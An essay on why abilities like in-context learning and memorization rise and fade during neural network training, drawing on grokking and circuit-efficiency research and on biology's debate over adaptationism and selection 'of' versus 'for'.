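# Transient and reversed structures in neural network training as evidence about selection

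## What it means to say that training selected a structure

Neural networks develop abilities and internal mechanisms during training, and some of these later fade, are replaced or take on a different role. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to label handwritten characters. It first learned to do this by using labeled examples in its input. With further training, it stopped using the examples and relied on associations stored in its weights instead, while its error on the training task kept falling.

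Further training on the same task took away the network's skill with examples, which is a problem for a common way of explaining what networks do. When a trained model has an ability that clearly helps with the training task, people say that training selected for it. Anyone who had examined this network at the height of that skill would have said the same, and would probably have expected the skill to last. The explanation was either wrong or right about something narrower than it seemed. Deciding which requires some terms from machine learning and more from biology, where people have argued over this inference since the nineteenth century.

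### Loss, gradients and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the loss measures how wrong its outputs are on the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight alone moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight θᵢ becomes θᵢ − η ∂L/∂θᵢ, where L is the loss and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a solution that needs large weights lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring them.

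Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, which lets them later examine what the network was doing partway through. They often look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, many circuits include attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared on the first page, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Such copying is one way to do in-context learning (ICL), which means solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means solving it from associations stored in the weights during training.

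ICL and IWL can give the same answers on ordinary training examples, so accuracy on those examples doesn't show which one a network is using. Researchers therefore also test on inputs unlike the training data, chosen so that the two give different answers. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, each character kept the same label throughout training, and the network could either find the label among the examples in front of it or recall it. The ICL test randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes of characters in each sequence. Recalling the old labels doesn't help on this test, so a network can beat 50% only by using the examples in the sequence. Training never includes such inputs, so no step of gradient descent responds directly to the score on them.

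### The quarrel over adaptationism

An adaptationist explanation accounts for a trait by saying that selection favored it for what it does. The best-known attack on the habit of explaining traits this way is "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In architecture, spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches when a builder sets a dome on them. Those in the basilica of San Marco in Venice are a by-product of the arches, but mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics. In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arose as a by-product of something else rather than because selection favored it.

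Gould and Lewontin also complained about standards of evidence. An ingenious biologist can think up a use for almost any trait, and another if the first story fails, without ever asking whether the trait might have a different kind of origin. Critics call the results just-so stories, after Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* quotes Gould and Lewontin's warning against confusing the use of a structure with the main evolutionary reason for its existence.

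Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, traced part of the trouble to the word "adaptation", which biologists had defined both by historical genesis (selection built the feature for its present role) and by current utility (the feature helps now, however it arose). A feature can meet one definition but not the other. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, an adaptation that housed cellulose-digesting bacteria in our ancestors but no longer helps, and of reading, a very useful skill that selection never built. They class the appendix as a vestige, a structure left over from an earlier stage that no longer does its former work. A scaffold is a temporary structure that later structures needed in order to form. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay that applies these ideas to attention heads, offers a rough biological parallel, webbing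 that served for gliding before an animal had wings.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a finer distinction, between selection *of* and selection *for*. *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* (Sober 1984) illustrates it with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of perforated discs whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. When the toy is shaken, the smallest balls end up lowest. Balls of the same size also have the same color, and the smallest are black. The toy selects *for* small balls, because smallness gets a ball through the holes. There is selection *of* black balls, since they reach the bottom, but no selection for blackness, because small balls would still fall through if they were painted white.

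The distinction carries over to networks fairly easily. Suppose an induction head forms in a language model because written text repeats names and phrases, and copying them lowers the loss. The same head may let the model pick up an invented code from a few examples in a prompt, even though the training data contained nothing like it. In that case, training selected for copying. There was also selection of a head that can handle invented codes, but only incidentally, in the way the toy selects black balls.

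Adaptationists have a good answer to the charge of storytelling, which is that a hypothesis about function makes predictions and can fail. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separates the empirical thesis that selection alone explains most traits from the advice to look for adaptation first. A biologist can follow the advice and still drop the adaptive explanation for a particular trait when the data contradict it. Steven Orzack and Sober proposed a protocol for testing whether selection alone explains a trait. One model of the trait's evolution includes only selection, and a rival adds other influences, such as random drift or limits on how the organism can develop. Selection suffices as an explanation if the first model predicts the trait quantitatively, and equally well across the individuals in the population, where the rival does not. This standard is demanding, and when Orzack and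 Sober searched the literature, they found only four analyses that contained the assessments it requires.

A researcher who saves checkpoints can examine a network's training history and rerun training with different data or without weight decay, whereas biologists mostly cannot observe the history they argue about. Just-so stories, which are plausible but untested explanations of why a structure was selected, are therefore less excusable in machine learning than they were in biology.

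### How far training resembles natural selection

All this would be beside the point if training had nothing in common with natural selection. It does have something in common with it, and the biologist Steven Frank has shown what. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, starts from R. A. Fisher's account of how the mean fitness w̄ of a population changes:

Δw̄ = **b** · Δ**p** + **p**′ · Δ**b**

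Here **p** lists the frequencies of the genes, **p**′ their frequencies after the change, and **b** the average effect of each gene on fitness. The first term is the change that comes from shifting gene frequencies while the effects stay fixed, which is what Fisher meant by natural selection. The second term is the change that comes from anything that alters the effects themselves, including changes in the other genes that accompany each gene. The Price equation uses the same algebra to split change in the average of any trait. Frank argues that gradient descent resembles the first term because it also adjusts each part according to its partial effect, with the rest held constant.

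The second term makes reversals unsurprising. A partial effect holds only at the training step where it is computed. A circuit can lower the loss at step 5,000 and contribute nothing at step 50,000 because other weights have come to perform the same function, even if the data and the objective stay the same.

The resemblance between training and natural selection is limited because training has no obvious population. Natural selection needs variation in a trait, inheritance of that variation, and differences in fitness that result from it. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights in a calculated direction, rather than producing rival networks and keeping the best. The philosopher Justin Garson has tried to extend the notion of function beyond reproducing organisms. His definition, as Bourrat (2021) quotes it, allows a trait to gain a function through differential retention as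 well as differential reproduction, but still "within a population". One could reply that the circuits inside a network are the population and that training retains some at the expense of others. This stretches the word "population", since two circuits can share the same weights and it is unclear how to count them, though I doubt that the word matters much.

Reinforcement learning is closer to biological selection. In a common setup, the model produces many outputs for one prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The outputs form a population with variation and unequal success, but the weights that produce them still change by gradient steps.

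For ordinary training, "training selected for this circuit" can only mean that gradient steps built or strengthened the circuit because doing so lowered the loss, given all the other weights at the time. This leaves open whether the circuit would still lower the loss after those weights change.

### Origin, maintenance and persistence

People who say that training selected a structure may be making any of three claims, none of which implies the next. The origin claim is that the structure arose because it lowered the loss. The maintenance claim is that training keeps it now because it still lowers the loss. The persistence claim is that it would survive more training.

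Philosophers of biology distinguished why a trait arose from why it persists when they asked what gives a trait a function. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths held that an effect of a trait is its function only if selection recently favored the trait for that effect, partly because original causes can be very different from present ones (feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, and served for flight only later). Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objected that a useful trait can stay in a population without any recent selection for its useful effect. There may have been no variants for selection to remove, or selection may have removed them because of some other effect. His example is the mouse gene Syk, which biologists studied for its apparent role in making certain immune cells. When they bred mice without it, most died during development or just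 after birth, apparently because blood vessel development also depends on the gene.

A circuit can persist in a trained network even if training did not select it for the function under study. If changing the circuit would not affect the loss, the gradient does not change it, so it can remain. If its weights also serve another computation, training may preserve them for that computation instead. When a researcher disables an attention head and performance drops, the result shows that the head does something, but possibly not the thing under study.

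Weight decay narrows the first possibility. Griffiths, in the account that Schwartz criticizes, counted selection as recent if it fell within a period long enough for a useless trait to have visibly degenerated, as eyes do in cave-dwelling species. We can calculate this period for a network trained with weight decay. A weight that the gradient does not support shrinks to (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of its original size after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.001 and λ at 0.1, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps, and less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after 100,000 steps. If a circuit is still at full strength by then, something in the gradient is rebuilding it, but we can't yet tell what, for the reason the mice illustrate.

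To say that a structure will persist is to make a prediction about further training, and whether it holds depends on what that training consists of. Singh and colleagues found that researchers had assumed in-context learning, once it emerged, would persist as long as the loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs for 50 million steps.

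### The three claims applied to one curve

In a hypothetical example, a network is tested during training on two-choice questions whose inputs are unlike the training data. Its accuracy rises from 50%, the level of guessing, to 90% by step 10,000, stays there until step 20,000, and returns to 50% by step 100,000. The training loss falls throughout.

The climb gives the origin claim only some support. It shows that gradient descent built something that can pass the test, but not that it did so because this structure lowered the loss. The ability could be a by-product of a structure with a different function. To check, one could load the checkpoint from step 8,000, disable the circuit responsible, and see whether the loss on training examples rises, and on which examples. The later fall does not refute the origin claim, because it does not change whether the structure lowered the loss at step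 8,000.

A claim that training maintains an ability must specify the point in training it refers to. At step 15,000, the plateau in the accuracy curve is equally consistent with training actively maintaining the ability and with nothing having displaced it yet. At step 100,000 the ability is gone, so training is not maintaining it. This conclusion applies only to the behavior. The circuit may still be there, as a vestige or with a new function, while some other mechanism determines the answer. An accuracy curve would look the same in either case.

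The curve refutes only the persistence claim. A prediction at step 15,000 that the ability would survive another 85,000 steps would have been wrong. But the refutation applies only to this run, with its data and settings. Singh and colleagues found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights closely related to weight decay, could apparently stop in-context learning from disappearing in their experiments.

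The curve also cannot show that training selected *against* the ability, because the loss of the ability may be a by-product of changes that lowered the training loss for unrelated reasons. It also cannot show whether the structure that replaced the ability needed it in order to form. A researcher would have to keep the first structure from forming and see whether the second still appeared.

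## The view that training keeps the cheaper solution, with grokking as its best case

A structure can come and go even if training selects for the same thing throughout. Suppose a network can get its training examples right either by memorizing them or by applying a rule that also covers new ones. Memorizing is faster to learn, so it appears first. The rule takes longer to learn but needs smaller weights to give the same answers, and weight decay penalizes large weights at every step. Once the network has learned the rule, further training strengthens it and weakens the memorization. Both changes lower the same total, the error on the training examples plus the penalty on the weights.

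This explanation is adaptationist because it attributes both the rise and the fall of memorization to what training favored. The researchers who developed it were trying to explain one strange learning curve and do not call themselves adaptationists.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in the tables of mathematical operations. One such operation is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 plus 20 is 7, and the full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network trains on some of these entries and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

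The best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered nearly all the training entries correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the test entries until about step 100,000, and it approached a perfect test score only near step one million. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table for a harder operation (combining permutations of five objects), removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Of the changes to training tested, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the others.

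### The general circuit forms before the test score rises

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the rule develops gradually, even though an accuracy curve like this suggests that the network memorizes for a long time and then suddenly finds it. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, about 3,800 pairs. The network generalized after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), each of which was a single step of gradient descent.

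Nanda and colleagues then worked out that the trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For every possible answer c to a + b, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. If c is correct, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. A single frequency separates the answers poorly, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all reach 1 together only at the correct answer. Removing any one of the five from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

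Knowing which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back through training and look for them, with two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the five frequencies are missing. Memorized answers should be spread across all the frequencies, so removing five barely affects a network that has memorized. It does serious damage to a network that relies on the general circuit.

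The two measures divide the run into three phases. During memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400), training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was learning its examples without the five frequencies. During circuit formation (to epoch 9,400), training and test losses were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network still answered its training examples correctly but relied increasingly on the general circuit to do so. During cleanup (to epoch 14,000), excluded loss leveled off, the weights shrank sharply, and test loss dropped. The general circuit had formed well before test loss dropped, but the remaining memorization was still causing errors on unseen examples.

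In the networks Nanda and colleagues trained, weight decay was strong enough to do the cleanup. At their settings, a weight halves about every 690 steps if the gradient does not maintain it, so about 1% of it remains after the 4,600 epochs of cleanup. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a penalty or constraint that discourages complicated solutions).

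Both measures use the five frequencies found in the finished network, so they track the circuit that survived and would miss any that began to form on other frequencies and failed. They also show when the general circuit replaced memorization, but not whether it was cheaper.

### What makes a circuit cheap

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, supplied a definition of cost. For each possible answer, a network outputs a score called a logit, and a higher score means more confidence. Once all the training answers are right, the network can still reduce its error term by becoming more confident, and the usual way to do that is with larger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way. Varma and colleagues write the total as

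L = L_error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. If two circuits both get every training example right, the network can lower L by relying more on the more efficient one to produce its output.

On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing. With both conditions met, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When gradient descent learned the two tables equally fast, the delay disappeared.

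Efficiency also depends on the amount of training data. A general circuit already gives the right answer to a new example, so it does not have to change, but a memorizing circuit has to store the example, which takes more weight. The two are equally efficient at some number of examples, called the critical dataset size.

In an invented example, both circuits produce logits of the same size. The general circuit needs a squared weight norm of 900 regardless of the number of pairs, while the memorizing circuit needs 0.6 per pair. If α is 0.0002, the penalty is 0.0001 times the squared norm.

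| Training pairs | Penalty for the general circuit | Penalty for the memorizing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1,500 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The critical size, where the two penalties are equal, is 1,500 pairs. A network that has memorized 3,000 pairs can halve its penalty by switching to the general circuit, while one that has memorized 500 would triple its penalty by switching. Doubling α would double every penalty in the table without changing the critical size.

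Varma and colleagues also measured the parameter norm that real networks needed to produce logits of a given size. They trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find, so that the networks could only memorize. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that only generalize, and checked that over 95% of the output came from the cosine method. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, and the generalizing networks did not. The measurements varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some generalizing ones.

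### Ungrokking

If the weight penalty decides which circuit survives, further training on a dataset below the critical size should make a grokked network return to memorizing. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and made two predictions that forgetting alone would not imply. First, across runs with smaller and smaller datasets, final test accuracy should drop abruptly near the critical size rather than decline steadily. Second, the strength of weight decay should not affect final accuracy, because it scales the penalty on both circuits equally.

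They trained a network on the whole table until it scored 100%, then continued training on a small subset until accuracy on the other pairs settled. Both predictions held. Accuracy on those pairs went from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results, though in a few the transition point moved with weight decay. Forgetting in neural networks usually comes from training on new material, but here the second stage used only pairs from the first, which had also included the test pairs.

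Ungrokking shows what training selects for, in Sober's sense. In ordinary grokking, the general circuit is also the more efficient one, so the result fits selection for either property. On a small subset, memorizing the few pairs is more efficient, and training removes the general circuit even though it still answers every training pair correctly. Training therefore selects *for* efficiency, and there is selection *of* general circuits when the dataset is large enough to make them more efficient, much as the toy selects black balls only while the small balls are black.

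These results make the efficiency account more than a just-so story. Nobody had reported ungrokking before, and a gradual decline would have counted against the theory, as would a threshold that moved with weight decay on most tasks. The account still does not meet the standard that Orzack and Sober set for biologists, because its predictions were qualitative and Varma and colleagues did not test them against a rival model.

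The critical size was also less consistent than the theory suggests. One network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked held that level with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical size is "oversimplified", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds. Efficiency alone therefore does not determine which circuit a network learns, even in this very simple task.

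### Grokking without weight decay

A more serious problem is that the theory requires a penalty on less efficient solutions, and the best-known example of grokking had no explicit one. Power and colleagues turned off weight decay in their run on division to show how long generalization could be delayed. Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favor efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect. This could be right, but it is also the kind of fallback story that Gould and Lewontin criticized, and it needs evidence of its own.

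In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once a network has every training answer right, most of each update scales up all the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Eventually the correct logit is so much larger than the others that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer then becomes zero, and learning stalls. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with a less steep one, networks grokked without weight decay, even as their weight norm rose. When they instead removed the scaling part of each update, networks generalized quickly, without an initial phase in which they only memorized. They think weight decay helps mainly by limiting the scaling and the rounding errors.

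If they are right, weight decay may only keep learning going long enough for the general circuit to form, so a network's failure to grok without it does not show that weight decay causes the preference for that circuit. A rising weight norm does not refute the efficiency account either, because efficiency is the ratio of logit size to weight norm, and logits can grow faster than the norm. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the correct logit's lead relative to the weight norm after the network gets every training answer right. This relative lead is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and it grows without weight decay, although rounding errors would stop the growth early.

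Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the rounding directly and kept the usual function. On one task, the sum of two squares modulo 97, networks trained without weight decay using the standard code reached 61% test accuracy and then fell to 23%. With the corrected code, accuracy kept rising to 85%. Weight decay still seems to help, since the corrected code reached 100% on the same task when they added it, although they also changed an optimizer setting.

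A rounding error caused the collapse, in which the network learned a general solution and then largely lost it. A reversal alone therefore doesn't show that training selected memorization because it was more efficient.

### Whether the cost has to be weight norm

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. One favors sparse weights, meaning that most are zero, and another favors low-rank weight matrices, which can be built from a few underlying patterns. Both produced grokking on modular addition. With the sparsity penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalized. Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) for any penalty that favors a solution that generalizes.

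The same trade-off appears outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They proposed that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. This broadens the view but makes it easier to misuse. Almost any solution is simple by some measure, so the claim that training keeps the simplest one is informative only if the researcher names the measure beforehand. Varma and colleagues did, as did Notsawo and colleagues, who chose the penalty themselves.

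Researchers still disagree about the role of the weight norm. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced grokking to a mismatch between training loss, which is low at any large enough norm, and test loss, which is low only in a middle range. Two studies from 2026 fit the idea that the norm must fall before a network groks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that five networks of equal width grokked at similar norms. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 297 of 356 training runs grokked, and the norm at that point was typically 42% of its value when the network finished memorizing. Both results are correlations, and the norm could be falling for some other reason.

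Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the weight norm directly. They let a network train freely and recorded its norm when it grokked. Then they repeated the run from the same starting weights and, once the network had memorized its data, rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the recorded value. The network grokked at every norm they tried on this task, but the median time rose from 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the recorded norm to 4,077 at 1.0 and 27,925 at 1.3. If they had stopped at 20,000 steps, the highest norm would have appeared to prevent grokking.

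No particular norm is necessary, though a high one causes a long delay. This counts against a strict threshold but is consistent with circuit efficiency, because even when the total norm is fixed, the network can raise its logits by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. Truong and colleagues also found that holding the norm fixed had only weak effects in a network with LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the signals between layers, because the size of most weights then has little effect on the output. This limit matters for larger models because language models generally include LayerNorm or something similar, although Nanda and colleagues left it out of their network.

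Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and argue that neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm can be the main explanation of grokking. They took a network that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 and used it to teach a second network arithmetic modulo 107. They trained the student to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. The student generalized from 20% of the modulo 107 table without weight decay and with a rising norm, whereas networks without a teacher failed to generalize even after 30,000 steps.

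This is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency than it seems. A teacher's probabilities carry information about the general solution, so training a student on them does not compare the two circuits under the original conditions. The 20% also may not be below the critical size defined by Varma and colleagues, who put it at under 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the table, for addition modulo 113. They noted that this is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had seen grokking. Between those two sizes, the general circuit could be more efficient and still take too long to learn.

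Efficiency does not explain why general circuits are slow to learn, and Varma and colleagues leave that question open. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as depending on how quickly a network can memorize compared with how quickly it can generalize. In its experiments on modular arithmetic, smaller networks could generalize without delay even when they had the capacity to memorize the whole dataset. Delayed generalization can also occur without memorization. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that could not memorize its noisy training data, yet its test error plateaued and then fell abruptly. A late jump in test performance is therefore not enough to show that a more efficient circuit has displaced a less efficient one. Nanda and colleagues could show this because they had identified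 the general circuit and could measure the network's performance with and without it.

It is also unclear how far the account extends beyond small networks and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp transition only when a task has one solution that is learned quickly but is inefficient and another that is learned slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits that each handle part of a task, and these circuits vary in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned.

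They suggested that circuit efficiency explains why in-context learning lasted in the networks of Singh, Chan and colleagues when training used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Using the examples in the input is a general method, so weight decay should favor it when the dataset is large enough. But circuit efficiency does not explain why, without weight decay, the networks switched from the general method to memorized associations, the reverse of what happens in grokking.

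## The view that competing strategies also help each other, with in-context learning as its best case

Competition explains part of why networks trained without weight decay lose in-context learning (ICL). If two strategies need the same parts of a network, the one that gives the lower loss in the long run should eventually replace the other. This makes it puzzling that the losing strategy appears at all. One answer is that two strategies can compete for some parts of a network and share others, so progress toward one makes the other easier to learn. The structure that later replaces a transient one could therefore have helped it form.

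### A task that either strategy can solve

Singh and colleagues built their 2023 experiments on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from different alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each input contains eight labeled drawings followed by a ninth, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the query, and three show one other character, so repeating the most common label does not work. Because each character always has the same label, ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) both give the right answer.

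The ICL test uses random labels, so recall doesn't help. In the IWL test, none of the examples shows the query character, so they are no help in labeling it. Guessing on the IWL test is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

The standard network had 12 layers and was trained for up to 50 million steps (1.6 billion sequences). Its accuracy on the ICL test peaked some time after step 500,000 and then fell, while its IWL accuracy slowly rose. The network already answered its training sequences correctly, so the continuing fall in training loss came from the increasing probability it assigned to those answers.

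In earlier work, ICL faded when some training inputs contained no example of the query character, which is unsurprising because ICL cannot answer such inputs. In the new runs, ICL faded even though every training input contained the examples it needs.

### What changes the peak and the decline

| Change to the network or data | Effect on ICL |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect on the peak, similar rate of decline |
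| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| More characters (1,600 to 12,800) | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderately skewed character frequencies | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Extremely skewed character frequencies | ICL never appears |
| Moderate L2 regularization | No decline during the run |

Adding layers did not prevent ICL from fading, and ICL peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one. The number of characters mattered more than the number of drawings of each. With the total fixed at 256,000 drawings, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each supported ICL better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network sees each character less often, which would make its label harder to memorize.

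Words in natural text have very unequal frequencies, so the experiments also varied how skewed the character frequencies were, making each character's frequency proportional to 1/rankᵅ. At α = 1, where the most common character appears twice as often as the second, ICL peaked much later. At α = 2, where the most common character accounts for about 61% of draws, the network solved the task from its weights and never developed ICL.

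Moderate L2 regularization kept ICL from declining for as long as the runs lasted, and IWL faded instead, which suggests that ICL needs smaller weights. At strengths above 0.0001, ICL did decline, even though these networks never learned IWL. A decline in ICL therefore does not by itself show that IWL displaced it.

The evidence for competition comes mainly from the wider networks. Extra width might make ICL easier to learn, so Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Width consistently improved IWL but not ICL, so it probably protects ICL by giving the network enough capacity for both strategies. Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not stop ICL from fading, but weight decay on the image encoder or the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored associations, slowed the decline.

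None of this explained why ICL appeared in the first place. In 2023, Singh and colleagues could only suggest quirks of the optimizer or starting weights that happened to favor it.

### A hybrid replaces in-context learning

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyze part by part. ("Coopetition" is a term from game theory for competitors who also cooperate.) Their transformer had two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each input contained two labeled drawings and a query, and one of the drawings showed the same character as the query. They trained the model on 12,800 characters, most of which they made by flipping and rotating Omniglot's originals.

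They used four tests. To see how the tests differ, suppose that during training, character X always has label 24, Y has 25, A has 7 and B has 8, and that the query is a new drawing of X.

| Test | Examples in the input | Answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 | Using the pairing in the input |
| IWL | A with 7, B with 8 | 24 | Recalling the label unaided |
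| CIWL | A with 24, B with 8 | 24 | Recalling which of the two labels belongs to X |
| Flip | X with 25, Y with 24 | 25 or 24 | 25 indicates ICL, 24 indicates CIWL |

In context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a network has stored which label goes with which character but can use that knowledge only when the correct label appears in the input. In tests where it does, the researchers compared only the two labels present, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

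ICL rose first and dominated the Flip test. From about 3 million to 20 million sequences, both strategies were present and the balance moved steadily toward CIWL, which eventually took over completely. Accuracy on the IWL test stayed close to zero. Even in a run 16 times as long, it reached only 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing.

The 2023 conclusion that ICL gives way to IWL therefore needs correcting, at least for this network, because the strategy that replaces ICL is a hybrid that still depends on the input. This dependence doesn't hurt performance in training, where the input always includes the right label. A researcher who ran only the ICL and IWL tests would have seen the network fail both and still solve its task.

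In the larger networks of 2023, IWL did rise, though slowly. An appendix to that study also reports tests with fixed image representations, in which networks scored better when the right label appeared beside the wrong drawing than when that label was absent. The hybrid may well have contributed there too.

### One layer stays and the other changes

The small network's input has five positions: a drawing, its label, a second drawing, its label, and the query. When the network uses ICL, it uses the standard induction circuit. First-layer heads at each label position attend to the position just before it and copy in information about the drawing there, so the label position represents both the label and its drawing. Second-layer heads at the query position then attend to the label whose drawing resembles the query and copy that label to the output.

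CIWL uses the same second-layer heads, which still find a matching label position and copy its label. But the first-layer heads now attend to their own position instead of the previous one, so a label position carries information about its label, not the drawing beside it. Singh and colleagues think the first layer turns each label into something like a typical image of its character, which the second layer can compare with the query as before, though they could not verify this directly.

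They tested the division of labor by swapping layers between checkpoints. First they gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. After an initial flat stretch, ICL still rose and fell almost exactly as in the original run, so changes in the second layer do not cause the switch from ICL to CIWL. Then they put the input embedding and first layer from one checkpoint into all the later ones, which then behaved like that earlier checkpoint. The switch therefore happens in the first layer.

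The finished network relies heavily on both layers. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's matching step lowered accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to what the second layer copies lowered accuracy to 59.3%. But a network with only one layer learned CIWL equally well from the same data, so the task does not require two layers.

The second-layer heads don't quite fit the idea of a vestige, because they still do useful matching and copying after ICL has disappeared. But a researcher who recognized them as induction heads at the end of training would be wrong to infer that the network was using ICL.

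### Borrowing weights from the other strategy

Singh and colleagues found that ICL formed more easily on ordinary data, where another strategy also works, than on data that only ICL can solve. They produced the ICL-only data by pairing characters and labels at random in each sequence. A network trained on it from scratch got stuck on a plateau and learned very slowly. If ICL appears because it lowers the loss, it should have appeared readily on this data.

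They then repeated the training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary run, when CIWL was dominant. ICL formed quickly because the rest of the circuit was already there and the first layer only had to learn to attend to the previous position.

The borrowed weights came from a network that had used ICL earlier, which may have confounded this result. To remove this confound, the researchers trained another network on data that could be solved only with CIWL and borrowed its second layer at various points in training. Weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences let ICL form on the ICL-only data, so circuitry that had never been used for ICL could still support it. Earlier and later weights did not let ICL form, and Singh and colleagues think the later ones had become too specialized for CIWL.

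They also took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data. ICL appeared and then faded as usual in runs continued from early checkpoints, but it never appeared in runs continued from later ones, where CIWL was fully formed. CIWL therefore helps ICL while partly formed but prevents it once complete.

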